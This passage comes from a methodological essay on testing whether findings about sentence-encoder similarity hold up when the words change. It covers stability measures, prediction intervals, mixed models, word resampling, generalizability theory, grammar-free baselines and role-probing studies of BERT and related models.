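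Replacing all the slots at once gives the broadest test but doesn't show which slot caused a change. Crossing the lists, which means pairing every noun list with every verb list, does show this. Five noun lists and five verb lists make 25 collections, but these contain only five independent samples of nouns, so the analysis can't treat all 25 as independent. Noël crossed two lists of six prompt framings each, and treating the 36 combinations as independent draws raised a reliability coefficient from 0.257 to 0.629.

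### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

With several coefficients and several ways to compare them, a researcher can nearly always find a measure on which a finding looks stable. Noël describes doing this in one analysis. Noël first required 75% agreement in sign between two halves of the data, found 70%, and reported the weaker conclusion. Noël then changed the rule to 90% agreement among the quarter of cases with the largest slopes, having already seen that agreement was higher there. This reversed the verdict, although the slopes had not changed. The published version uses the original threshold and a different statistic, and it reports the agreement figures only as description.

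A researcher with ten word sets might write down beforehand that the claim that MPNet weights subjects more than verbs fails if the verb coefficient is larger than the subject coefficient in two or more sets. A claim that subjects matter "about three times as much" needs a range for the ratio, such as 2 to 4, and a minimum number of sets whose ratio must fall within it. Based on the evidence so far, the first claim is much more likely to pass.

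### Ways to score stability

The intransitive sentences show how much the verdict depends on the measure. All the figures in this table come from the same published coefficients.

| Measure | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients that kept their sign | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rank correlation of coefficients | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Average absolute change | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
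| Correlation of coefficients | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Ratio of subject to verb | 3.1 → 2.1 | 3.9 → 2.3 | 2.2 → 1.3 |
| R-squared | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| R-squared on new sentences with the original coefficients | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

Scoring a replication by the sign of each coefficient is almost useless, because sharing a word nearly always makes two sentences more similar and every encoder gets a perfect score. The sign of a difference between coefficients, such as the subject coefficient minus the verb coefficient, is more informative because a reversal would contradict the finding.

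Comparing rank order detects the change in BERT's adverb result, but it does not distinguish small gaps from large ones. For MPNet on transitive sentences, the coefficient for "first object is second subject" fell from second to last among the four kinds of single-noun overlap, even though the four coefficients were within 0.17 of each other in the original study and within 0.09 in the replication.

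For more than two sets, Kendall's *W* summarises the agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether the same languages are easy and hard for seven language models, and got values from 0.31 to 0.91 depending on the benchmark. The interpretation of *W* depends on the number of rankings, because unrelated rankings average 0.5 when there are two of them and 0.1 when there are ten. BERT's two rankings of the five coefficients give a *W* of 0.7, which is only 0.2 above the average for two unrelated rankings.

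The average absolute change is easy to understand, but it gives a change of 0.2 the same weight whether the coefficient started at 0.3 or at 2.3. It also depends on the unit set by z-scoring. The correlation would be 1 even if every coefficient doubled, and one large coefficient can keep it high when the others match poorly.

Ratios of coefficients don't depend on the unit set by z-scoring, and they are close to the claims researchers want to make. But they are unstable when the denominator is small. DistilRoBERTa's ratio of subject to determiner fell from 34 to 20, mostly because the determiner coefficient rose from 0.07 to 0.11. When averaging ratios over several sets, it helps to take logarithms first, so that ratios of 3 and 1/3 count as equally far from 1.

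If R-squared stays the same, the equation fits both sets of sentences equally well, but its coefficients may still differ. DistilRoBERTa's R-squared was 0.71 on both sets, while its verb coefficient rose by 56%.

The last row of the table applies the coefficients from one word set to the sentences of another and measures how much of the variation they explain. Least squares makes this easy to approximate from published figures. If set A's coefficients predict set B's z-scored cosines, the loss compared with B's own regression is

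$$R^2_B - R^2_{A \to B} \approx \sum_k \left(\beta_k^A - \beta_k^B\right)^2 p_k(1-p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the proportion of pairs that share slot $k$. For BERT, the change in the adverb coefficient costs 0.51² × 0.25, or 0.065, the change in the subject costs 0.62² × 0.107, or 0.041, and the other three cost about 0.015 together. The total is 0.12, so the original coefficients would explain 0.31 of the variation in the new sentences, against 0.43 for coefficients fitted to them. MPNet loses only 0.02.

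This is the best single check on the whole equation because it weights each change by its effect on the similarities. It is therefore less sensitive to changes in minor predictors. The 38% rise in MPNet's verb coefficient, for example, lowers the score by only 0.015. Good prediction also doesn't show that the predictors are the right ones. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, fitting the feature weights to the data improved predictions on held-out data for both the correct model and a wrong rival, but didn't consistently make the two easier to tell apart.

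The main score should be the quantity the claim is about, usually a difference or ratio of two coefficients. Prediction between sets is a useful second score, and a table of all the coefficients lets readers calculate other scores.

### Why report raw cosines too?

Z-scoring the cosines makes different encoders comparable, but a lexical replication compares an encoder with itself. In that case z-scoring mainly adds a problem, because new verbs can change the subject coefficient. In the raw cosines, each slot's coefficient depends almost entirely on the words used in that slot.

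Raw coefficients can't replace z-scored ones, because comparisons between encoders need a common unit. The simplest solution is to report the mean and standard deviation of the cosines for each word set, so that readers can multiply a z-scored coefficient by the standard deviation to recover the raw one. For BERT's subject coefficient, this would show how much of the fall came from the difference in standard deviation between the word sets.

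### How many word sets?

Suppose a coefficient varies from one word set to the next with some true standard deviation, and a researcher estimates it from $n$ sets as $s$. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are quantiles of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. *Interval estimation for the variance* explains the method and its reliance on normality.

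For the next word set, the relevant range is a prediction interval. *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005) derives it from the fact that the gap between the mean so far, $\bar{x}$, and the next value follows a *t* distribution once divided by its estimated standard deviation:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

Here $t_{n-1}$ is the 97.5% quantile of the *t* distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

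| Word sets | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of $s$ | Half-width of the 95% prediction interval, as a multiple of $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.1 |

In the intransitive sentences, MPNet's subject coefficient exceeded its verb coefficient by 1.52 with the original words and by 1.13 with the new ones. These differences have a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation $s$ of 0.39/√2, or 0.28. With two word sets, the prediction interval is 1.33 ± 15.6 × 0.28, or about −3.0 to 5.6. These two differences alone don't rule out that a third word set would reverse the finding.

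If ten sets had given the same mean and $s$, the interval would be 1.33 ± 2.4 × 0.28, or about 0.7 to 2.0. This excludes zero, so the researcher could expect subjects to come out ahead of verbs again in the next set. Adding more sets would narrow the interval slowly, but never below about two standard deviations on either side, because word sets differ. A confidence interval for the average difference would keep shrinking, but it doesn't predict the result for a single new set.

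The interval for two sets is implausibly wide. A difference of −3 would require a verb coefficient larger than any coefficient in the published intransitive results. In MPNet, the difference between nouns and verbs also has the same direction in the other sentence types, though they share some of their words. A researcher could include this evidence in a Bayesian analysis, but the calculation here shows only how little information the two sets provide by themselves.

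Normality is also doubtful for some coefficients. The adverb coefficient is based on a single distance, which can't be negative and may occasionally be very large. The noun coefficient averages 28 distances, so it should be closer to normal. Taking logarithms helps with skewed coefficients. Collecting more sets doesn't fix the problem for a prediction interval, because the distribution of a single future value doesn't depend on how many sets were collected.

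A cruder calculation avoids the assumption. If subjects beat verbs in all of $n$ independently drawn sets, the 95% upper confidence limit on the proportion of sets in which verbs would beat subjects is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This is 78% for two sets and 26% for ten. Getting it below 5% takes 59 sets, or 15,104 short sentences. An encoder can process those quickly, but finding 472 suitable nouns and 236 verbs that fit with them is harder.

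### Alternatives to separate fits

The simplest analysis treats each word set as one observation. It fits the regression separately to each of the ten sets, then calculates the mean, standard deviation and intervals from the ten coefficients. The 32,640 pairs within a set don't need to be independent, because they are used only to produce one coefficient. This is the best default when the sets are equal in size and share no words.

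A mixed-effects model fits all the word sets at once. For the subject slot, it replaces the fixed coefficient $\beta_1$ with $\beta_1 + b_{1s}$, where $b_{1s}$ is the deviation of word set $s$ and comes from a normal distribution whose standard deviation the model estimates. If the sets are equal in size and don't overlap, the result will be close to that of separate fits. The model is more useful when sets differ in size or share words, or when the researcher wants to test whether something like word frequency explains the deviations.

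The deviations for each word set have to apply to the coefficients, not only to the intercept. A model with only a random intercept lets word sets differ in their average similarity but assumes the subject effect is the same in all of them, which is what the replication is meant to test. Frossard and Renaud describe a psychology article on make-up, face preferences and hormone levels that its authors retracted solely because they used a random intercept where the design needed a more complex structure.

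A model can also be too complex for the data. With $q$ random coefficients, all free to correlate, it has $q(q+1)/2$ variances and covariances. The intercept and five slots of the intransitive template would give 6 × 7/2 = 21, far too many to estimate from ten word sets. In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) re-analysed an experiment with 56 people and 32 items whose full model had 72 such parameters. The software produced estimates that looked reasonable, but the data supported only three variances and perhaps a correlation. They recommend removing components that the data don't support. Dropping the correlations is often the largest simplification, and in the intransitive example it leaves six variances.

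The random effects can also belong to individual words. Each row then involves two nouns, two verbs and so on, and the statistical model needs a term for each word in a pair. This makes sense for a single large collection with dozens of words per slot and no separate sets to compare.

Resampling words suits the same situation and needs fewer assumptions. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, developed the method for studies that compare brain recordings with models through the distances between stimuli. Applied to a pair regression, it works like this:

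1. Draw as many nouns as the collection has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same for the verbs and the other slots.
3. Collect the sentence pairs that the drawn words make, leaving out comparisons of a word with its own duplicate.
4. Refit the regression.
5. Repeat a thousand times and take the standard deviation of each coefficient.

Resampling sentence pairs instead would treat them as independent and make the coefficients look far too precise. Schütt and colleagues simulated a similar mistake. They created two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli and compared them on smaller samples. Tests that allowed for variation between participants but not between stimuli wrongly found a difference between the models in up to 60% of cases, against an intended rate of 5%. The rate stayed below 5% for the tests that resampled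 stimuli.

In their simulations, resampling stimuli estimated uncertainty accurately with about 40 or more stimuli and overestimated it with fewer. Eight nouns are far fewer than that, and two adverbs are too few for resampling to work. Half of the resamples would contain only one of the two adverbs, so the adverb coefficient couldn't be estimated. The other half would all contain the same distance between "quickly" and "slowly", so the raw coefficient would wrongly appear to have no uncertainty.

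Resampling whole word sets has the opposite bias and makes the variance too small. With $n$ word sets, the resampled variance is $(n-1)/n$ of the correct value, or half for two sets and nine tenths for ten. Because resampling participants has the same bias, Schütt and colleagues prefer an ordinary *t*-test when there are few participants. The same reasoning favours the *t*-based intervals above when there are few word sets.

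### Comparing models

When a study compares how much weight different encoders give to subjects, their ranking can depend on the word set. Suppose encoder A has a subject coefficient of 2.2 with one word set and 1.6 with another, while encoder B has 1.8 and 2.0. A ranks higher with the first set, but B ranks higher with the second. This is a model-by-set interaction, meaning that the change of words affects the encoders differently. Testing more sentences made from the first set would only confirm that A has the larger coefficient with those words.

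Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, measures how much such interactions limit a comparison. It treats each score as the outcome of several choices and divides the variance of the scores between them. Here the parts are:

- $\sigma^2_m$, the variance between models in their average over all possible word sets
- $\sigma^2_s$, the variance between word sets that affects all models equally
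- $\sigma^2_{ms}$, the variance of the model-by-set interaction
- $\sigma^2_e$, the residual, meaning variation between batches of sentences made from the same words

The reliability coefficient for a design with $k$ word sets and $n$ batches of sentences per set is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{kn}}$$

The ratio runs from 0, when the differences between the models' average scores are all noise, to 1, when they are all real. Noël gives a version with one more term, for designs in which the same test items appear under every prompt. The ratio omits the word-set variance $\sigma^2_s$ because a set that raises every model's score by the same amount does not change the differences between models. If the claim is about a model's absolute score, $\sigma^2_s$ divided by $k$ belongs in the denominator.

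Take invented values of 0.04 for the models, 0.06 for the interaction and 0.02 for the residual.

| Word sets ($k$) | Batches per set ($n$) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.02) = 0.33 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.0002) = 0.40 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0075 + 0.0025) = 0.80 |

Using a hundred times as many sentences raises the reliability from 0.33 to 0.40, and adding more cannot raise it further, because $n$ divides only the residual term. Using eight word sets raises it to 0.80, a conventional standard. In a collection like the 256 sentences, which already includes every combination of its words, adding sentences would require changing the words or the template.

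The size of the interaction varies. In Noël's comparison of models across 36 prompt pairs, the model-by-prompt interaction was 13.4 times the model-by-item interaction. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance on language understanding tests, but on reasoning tests the largest share, 46.3%, came from the model-by-benchmark interaction. Researchers therefore have to estimate the interaction for their own measurement, which requires several models and several word sets.

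Nikolaev and Padó's subject coefficients for the intransitive sentences give a rough estimate of reliability. With one score per encoder and word set, the interaction and the residual can't be separated, but the formula needs only their sum when $n$ is 1. The estimated reliability of a single word set is about 0.94 when all three encoders are included, but about 0.28 for the two sentence transformers alone. BERT's subject coefficient is so much lower than the other two that any word set would probably show the difference, while MPNet's and DistilRoBERTa's are too close to rank. Estimates from two word sets are very uncertain, but a reliability coefficient generally rises when the models being compared are more different, even if the measurement is no better. Noël saw one jump from nearly zero to 0.64 after adding a family of small models, and declined to report it as the reliability for that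 reason.

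## Can a finding survive new words and still be wrong?

It can, because re-testing with new words reveals only the errors that change with the words. If the template, the similarity measure or the rule for choosing nouns inflates a coefficient, it will inflate it with every word set, so the replication will appear to succeed.

The coefficient that a researcher gets from word set $s$ can be split into three parts:

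$$\hat\beta_s = \beta + b + d_s$$

Here $\beta$ is the value the researcher wants to measure, $b$ is the error that all the word sets share, and $d_s$ is the deviation specific to one set. Averaging over more sets reduces the effect of the deviations but does not change $b$. Suppose the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.3 and $b$ is 0.5. With 25 independent word sets, the standard error of the mean is 0.3/5 = 0.06. The researcher then has a precise estimate of $\beta + 0.5$, and adding more word sets would make it more precise without removing the error of 0.5.

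The form of a regression can produce an error that survives new words. If the effects of the two nouns in a transitive sentence simply added up, the coefficient for sharing both nouns in the same roles would equal the coefficient for sharing the subject plus the one for sharing the object. In the coefficients that Nikolaev and Padó published, it is higher than that sum by 0.23 in MPNet, 0.18 in DistilRoBERTa and 0.16 in BERT. With the new words, the excess is 0.22, 0.16 and 0.14, which makes it one of the most stable quantities in the study. Their regression could detect the excess because it had a separate category for sharing both nouns. A regression with only SameSubj and a matching SameObj would have missed it both times. The excess matters little here because it is at most a tenth of the coefficient.

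The rule for choosing words is a bigger worry. Nikolaev and Padó's two noun lists both name simple, concrete things, so with either word set, an encoder that gave extra weight to concrete words of any kind would seem to give extra weight to nouns.

### An older dispute about relative clauses

A dispute from 2019 and 2020 shows that a pattern can persist with new words even when its interpretation is wrong. The dispute concerns LSTMs, a kind of network that transformers have since largely replaced, so it provides little evidence about current models.

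People who have read several sentences with the same structure come to expect that structure again, an effect called syntactic priming. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, adapted this into a test for language models. They trained an already trained model a little further on 20 sentences with one structure. Then they measured how much its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns) fell on 50 test sentences with the same structure or a different one. The more that training on one structure lowered surprisal on another, the more similar they took the model's representations of the two structures to be.

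The experiment used seven sentence structures. Five contained relative clauses, as in "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country." The other two joined verbs with "and", as in "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful country." Five lists of sentences were built from 223 verbs, 164 nouns, 24 adverbs and 78 adjectives. Within each list, the 20 training sentences and the 50 test sentences shared only function words, such as "that" and "by", and some modifiers, so a model that had only learned to expect "conspiracy" would do no better on the test.

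The study covered 75 LSTMs that differed in size, amount of training text and which portion of the text they saw. For all seven structures, surprisal fell more on average on the structure the models had just seen than on the others. Relative clauses also primed other kinds of relative clause more than they primed sentences with "and". Prasad and colleagues took this as a sign that the models tracked abstract properties of sentences.

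Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, tried the same test on two baselines that couldn't be using sentence structure. For the first, they trained 20 n-gram models, which predict each word from at most the three words before it. For the second, they kept the original LSTMs but shuffled the words within each of the 20 training sentences, then tested on normal sentences.

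| Result | Original LSTMs | n-gram models | LSTMs with shuffled training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures that primed themselves more than the others | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Relative clauses primed each other more than sentences with "and" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentences with "and" primed each other more than relative clauses | Yes | Yes | No, the reverse |

Both baselines also reproduced a finer pattern, in which relative clauses primed each other more if they matched in being passive or in leaving out "that". The n-gram models had an average effect of 0.610 when both properties matched and 0.572 when neither did. For the shuffled version, the figures were 0.65 and 0.43.

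Kodner and Gupta point to cues that any of these models could pick up. For instance, object relatives with "that" often contain the sequence "that the", while subject relatives with "that" never do. Shuffling destroys such sequences but keeps the words, including "by" and "and". These cues belong to the templates, so they appeared in all five lists and would also appear in a new list built from the same templates.

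The baselines had smaller effects than the original LSTMs, and each failed one of the two grouping tests that the LSTMs passed. Kodner and Gupta suspect that word order and word similarity together account for the LSTMs' larger effect. So they showed that passing this test isn't evidence of syntax, but left open whether those LSTMs represented syntax. They also object that the original study set no minimum effect size. Any significant difference counted as success, and the baselines produced many.

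Prasad and colleagues had run their own baseline, using models trained only on the 20 sentences. The fully trained models did no better than these at grouping all relative clauses together. The likely reason, as Prasad and colleagues note, is that every sentence without a relative clause contained "and". The fully trained models did do better on two narrower groupings, so function words learned from 20 sentences can't be the whole explanation. But an n-gram model learns common word sequences from ordinary text, which makes it a stricter comparison. The groupings also got weaker as the training text grew from 2 million to 20 million tokens, which casts further doubt on the measure.

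### A baseline for the pair regression

A simple hypothetical encoder with no grammar gives every word and punctuation mark its own vector, all of the same length and at right angles to one another, and represents a sentence as the average of its tokens' vectors. Any two of the five-token sentences in the intransitive collection then have a cosine of $k/5$, where $k$ is the number of tokens they share. After z-scoring, all five coefficients are about 1.0.

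MPNet's original coefficients were 2.26 for the subject and 0.07 for the determiner, so the template alone can't have produced them. The result about grammatical roles lacks the same support. An average ignores word order, so this artificial encoder gives "The robot chases the star" and "The star chases the robot" a cosine of exactly 1. Swapping the roles also made very little difference in the real encoders with either word set. This could mean that an encoder has no information about roles, or that it has the information but gives it little weight in the cosine.

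### Who did what to whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, examined this question with more varied words and several methods. They tested versions of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon trained only to predict words. None is a sentence transformer, and all are old by current standards.

In their first experiment, they compared 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with four variants of each, using cosine similarity. They represented each sentence by the embedding of a marker token in BERT and of the final full stop in the other models. Averaging the token embeddings instead gave qualitatively similar results. They rescaled each number in the representation so that a few very large ones couldn't dominate the cosine.

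The table lists the variants from most to least similar to the original. The order was the same for all four models. The cosines in the third column come from the artificial encoder described above, not from the study, and were computed with punctuation left out.

| Variant | Who saves whom | Cosine from shared words alone | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | 1.00 | Low |
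| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | 0.88 | High |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | 0.57 | High |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | 0.50 | Low |

The models scored a sentence with the opposite meaning as more similar to the original than the original's own passive form, which has the same meaning. The 117 students who provided human ratings found the passive more similar. They rated the two variants that kept the meaning as about equally similar to the original, and the two that reversed it as about equally dissimilar. Each student rated only four of these pairs, mixed in with unrelated ones to hide the purpose.

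Denning and colleagues resampled the 94 stimulus sets 5,000 times to estimate how far the result depended on the words. This gave a 95% interval for the probability that a randomly chosen set would show the models' preference for the reversed sentence over the passive. The interval was 95% to 100% for BERT, 88% to 98% for GPT-2, 87% to 97% for Persimmon and 77% to 91% for Llama 2. The result was very stable by the standards of a lexical replication.

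Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences these representations more than roles do. But an encoder that only counts words, and so has no syntax, puts all four variants in the same order. The original sentence contains "the" twice and three other words once each, so its word-count vector has a squared length of 4 + 3 = 7. The passive adds "was" and "by", which makes 9. The products of matching entries add up to 7, so the cosine similarity between the two sentences is 7/√(7 × 9), or 0.88. The reversed sentence has the same words as the original, so it scores 1. The models may well be sensitive to syntax, but this experiment can't distinguish that from counting shared words, and testing more nouns and verbs wouldn't help. The contrast with the human ratings doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

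The synonym results also address a gap in the 2023 study, which never filled a slot with synonyms. In these four models, keeping the exact words mattered more than keeping the meaning, since even the reversed sentence scored higher than the synonymous one. A sentence transformer, trained to give paraphrases similar embeddings, might behave differently.

#### Looking for roles inside the models

The second experiment used 1,200 sentences in 50 stimulus sets. Each set had 12 sentence structures, from the plain "The man gave the woman the milk" to passives that begin with "It was the milk", and each structure appeared in two versions with the giver and receiver swapped. The structures varied in voice (active or passive), the order of the two objects, and whether the sentence began with "It was". With so many structures, no simple rule based on word order or the word "by" was enough to determine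 whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver.

Denning and colleagues first compared cosines, grouping the sentence pairs by how many of the three features differed. In BERT, having the same roles made no significant difference for pairs that differed in one, two or three features. In GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, pairs that differed in one feature had higher cosines when their roles matched, as expected. For pairs that differed in two or three features, GPT-2 showed the reverse and the other two models showed no effect. When no feature differed, pairs with opposite roles had higher cosines in all four models, but the design may explain this, because pairs with exactly the same structure always have opposite roles. People rated sentences with the same roles as more similar at each of the three levels of difference tested.

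Next, they trained linear classifiers to tell from two sentences' representations whether the roles matched. They trained each classifier on ten of the structures and tested it on the other two. Most scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, had a 95% interval of 59% to 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures they held out.

The attention heads gave a different result. An attention head determines how much each word's representation draws on the other words, and its weights show how much each word attends to each of the others. Denning and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on these weights, but only for BERT, because the analysis required a model in which words attend to later words as well as earlier ones. Several of BERT's 144 heads did well. The best reached 79% accuracy and stayed between 78% and 80% however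 many features differed. In that head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver across most structures.

So BERT computes something close to "who did what to whom", even though the cosine between its sentence representations barely reflects it. A researcher who looked only at the cosines could have repeated the experiment with fifty more word sets, found a near-zero effect each time, and wrongly concluded that BERT has no information about roles.

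The weak results from the sentence representations don't prove that the information is missing from them either. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that it could be in other tokens or in a form that a linear classifier misses. Their classifiers also had to compare two sentences, while Zhang and McCoy's only had to identify the subject or object of one sentence, which they did with high accuracy in newer encoders.

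The classifiers behind the 79% result were tested on new structures but familiar words, because the same 50 sets supplied both the training and the test sentences. The result therefore generalizes across structures, but its stability across words is untested. A lexical replication instead tests new words in familiar structures.

### Similarity, encoding and use

A sentence like "the encoder represents subjects more strongly than verbs" can mean several things. It may mean that sharing a subject raises the cosine between two sentences' embeddings more than sharing a verb does, which is what a pair regression measures. It may mean that a classifier can recover the subject from the embedding more accurately than it can recover the verb. Or it may mean that the model, or a system built on it, relies more on the subject when it produces an output. To test this last claim, researchers have to change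 the representation and see what happens to the output.

Nastase and Merlo report some embeddings that are close together but differ in how informative they are, and others that are far apart but similarly informative. In RoBERTa, the average of a sentence's token embeddings lies close to the embedding of its marker token. Yet on one test of agreement between determiners and nouns, classifiers scored 0.66 with the average and 0.34 with the marker token. In Electra, where the two embeddings are almost at right angles, the scores were 0.97 and 0.92.

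Nastase and Merlo also trained a network to recognize the phrase structure of sentences from one kind of embedding and tested it on the others. This worked well in BERT and Electra, so the different embeddings seem to hold the information in the same form, despite the distance between them. However, these distances are between different embeddings of the same sentence, while a pair regression compares different sentences. They also left out sentence transformers, so their results are only indirect evidence about MPNet.

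An embedding can give much more room to one property than to another that is just as useful. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied why this happens, using networks where they controlled what there was to learn. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 zeros and ones and had to output two features of them. The easy feature was the value of one particular input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

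The network learned to report both the easy feature and the hard one perfectly on new data, but Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the network's last internal layer. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A feature present in 10% of examples also accounted for less of the variation than an equally difficult one present in 50%.

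Similar biases appeared in transformers. In one trained to answer questions about English sentences, a noun's identity accounted for much more of the variation in the representations near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural, apparently because there were more possible answers. The bias doesn't always run in the same direction. In some image networks, shape accounted for more of the variation than colour, although shape was the feature they learned most slowly.

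This matters for pair regressions because a coefficient measures nearly the same thing. Under the assumptions used earlier to derive the formula for $\beta_k$, a slot's raw coefficient is proportional to the variance of its fillers' vectors, so the ratio of two raw coefficients is roughly the ratio of the two slots' shares of the variation in the embeddings. If an encoder's embeddings vary less with the verb for reasons unrelated to how well it processes verbs, the verb coefficient will be low for almost any choice of verbs.

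Comparisons between whole networks have the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by the pattern of distances among their representations. By this measure, two networks that computed the same kind of hard features could be less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

They also tested directly whether the network used each feature. For each one, they took the difference between the typical representation when the feature was present and when it was absent. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference and checked the network's answers. Shifting the representation along the hard feature's direction changed every answer about that feature and, unless the shift was extremely large, none about the easy one. The hard feature even needed a smaller shift than the easy one.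 So the network relied fully on a feature that accounted for little of the variation in its representations. However, these were small networks trained to report each feature, and sentence transformers are not trained to report the verb.

How much the distinction matters depends on how the embeddings are used. If a search engine ranks documents by cosine, anything that changes the cosine directly affects the ranking, so a pair regression measures the relevant effects. A classifier trained on the embeddings may still be able to use a property with a small coefficient, but that property may be at a disadvantage. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' representations, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were strong predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

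### Do subjects matter because they are nouns?

In most of the 2023 templates, every subject is a noun, so a large SameSubj coefficient could mean that the encoder favours subjects or that it favours nouns wherever they occur. Replacing "cat" with "wolf" can't distinguish between these explanations, because it only replaces one noun in subject position with another.

The transitive sentences use the same nouns as subjects and objects, and sharing a noun had about the same effect in either position. Whether a noun is the subject or the object therefore matters little, but the advantage of nouns over verbs could still come from being nouns or from naming participants in the event.

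Nikolaev and Padó call this a potential weak point, so they added the gerund sentences, such as "Abandoning the plan was a big mistake". The gerund doesn't have the largest coefficient, as it should if being the subject were decisive. In DistilRoBERTa, for example, the coefficient was 0.70 for sharing the gerund, 1.01 for the noun in the predicate and 1.04 for a noun as the gerund's object.

The template also allows a comparison of different words in the same role, because the gerund's object could be a noun phrase, such as "the plan", or a pronoun ("it" or "them"). Sharing a noun had 2.3 times the effect of sharing a pronoun in MPNet and 2.1 times in DistilRoBERTa. Some of this difference may be because "the plan" has more tokens than "it", and so more weight in the average. But the ratio was only 1.4 in BERT, which also averages its tokens, so the sentence transformers seem to give extra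 weight to the noun.

This is reasonable evidence that part of speech matters, but grammatical role may matter as well. In MPNet, sharing the subject noun had about three times the effect of sharing the verb in the original intransitive sentences. In the gerund sentences, sharing a noun had only about 1.2 times the effect of sharing the gerund. A verb form may have more effect when it is in the subject, or gerunds may have more effect because they already behave partly like nouns. The words are also different, and "mistake", "failure", "solution" and "triumph" may be closer together than "cat", "planet" and "rain".

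Two more templates would separate these possibilities better. Sentences like "The painter is a doctor" can draw the subject and the predicate from the same set of nouns, so any difference between the two coefficients must come from position. The second template would compare "Completing the project was a mistake" with "The completion of the project was a mistake", which changes the part of speech but keeps the role and meaning nearly constant. If encoders favour nouns as such, "completion", "abandonment" and "continuation" should have larger coefficients than the matching gerunds.

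### Which check finds which error?

| Error that every word set repeats | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The template contains surface cues that produce the effect | Run a baseline without grammar, such as shuffled sentences or a count of shared words |
| The template ties two properties together, such as being a noun and being the subject | Add a template that separates them |
| All the fillers follow the same rule, such as concrete nouns only | Draw a word set that breaks the rule |
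| The regression assumes that effects add up | Add predictors for combinations of shared slots |
| The cosine barely reflects a property that the embedding contains | Train a classifier to recover it, and test on new words and new structures |
| The embedding contains a property that the model doesn't use | Change that part of the representation and measure the effect on the output |

The baseline should come first because it takes the least work. It needs no new sentences, and if a word count reproduces the finding, the other checks may be unnecessary. Kodner and Gupta also suggest grammatical nonsense sentences, which weaken the link between a structure and the words that plausibly occur in it. They considered banning all shared words, including function words, but this would rule out many of the structures researchers want to study.

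A new template usually needs new words too, so a changed coefficient could come from the template or the words. Keeping as many of the original filler words as possible reduces this ambiguity, as does running several word sets in both templates.

Interventions are the only check in the table that directly tests whether a system uses the information, and they need an output to measure. An encoder outputs only an embedding, so the researcher has to choose a system that takes the embedding as input, such as a classifier that answers "who was saved?" The researcher would use one set of nouns and verbs to estimate the direction that separates sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" from "The author saved the lawyer", then push the embeddings of sentences with different words along that direction. If the answers switch from one noun to the other while answers about the verb stay the same,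 the classifier relies on role information that isn't tied to the original words.

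## Does stability across words extend to other changes in the test sentences?

A lexical replication changes only the words that fill a sentence's template, but researchers can also change the template or whatever surrounds the sentence. The table lists five changes, roughly in order of how far each departs from the original sentence, "The dog quickly vanishes."

| Change | Example | Claim that a stable result would support |
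|---|---|---|
| New words, same template | The wolf suddenly bursts. | The finding holds for words like these in this template |
| Synonyms | The hound rapidly disappears. | The encoder responds to the meaning of a word as well as its form |
| New template | It was the dog that quickly vanished. | The finding holds for sentence structures like those tested |
| New surrounding text | A neighbour wrote to us. The dog quickly vanishes. | The finding doesn't depend on one context or instruction |
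| Natural text | A sentence from a newspaper | The finding applies to ordinary writing of that kind |

Tests with synonyms come after tests with new words because synonyms also change the regression. If a slot contains both "dog" and "hound", the regression needs an extra predictor for pairs of sentences that have different words with the same meaning in that slot. For an encoder that responds only to meaning, this predictor would have about the same coefficient as SameSubj.

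Nikolaev and Padó's six sentence types already go some way towards the third change, and nouns outweighed verbs in most of them.

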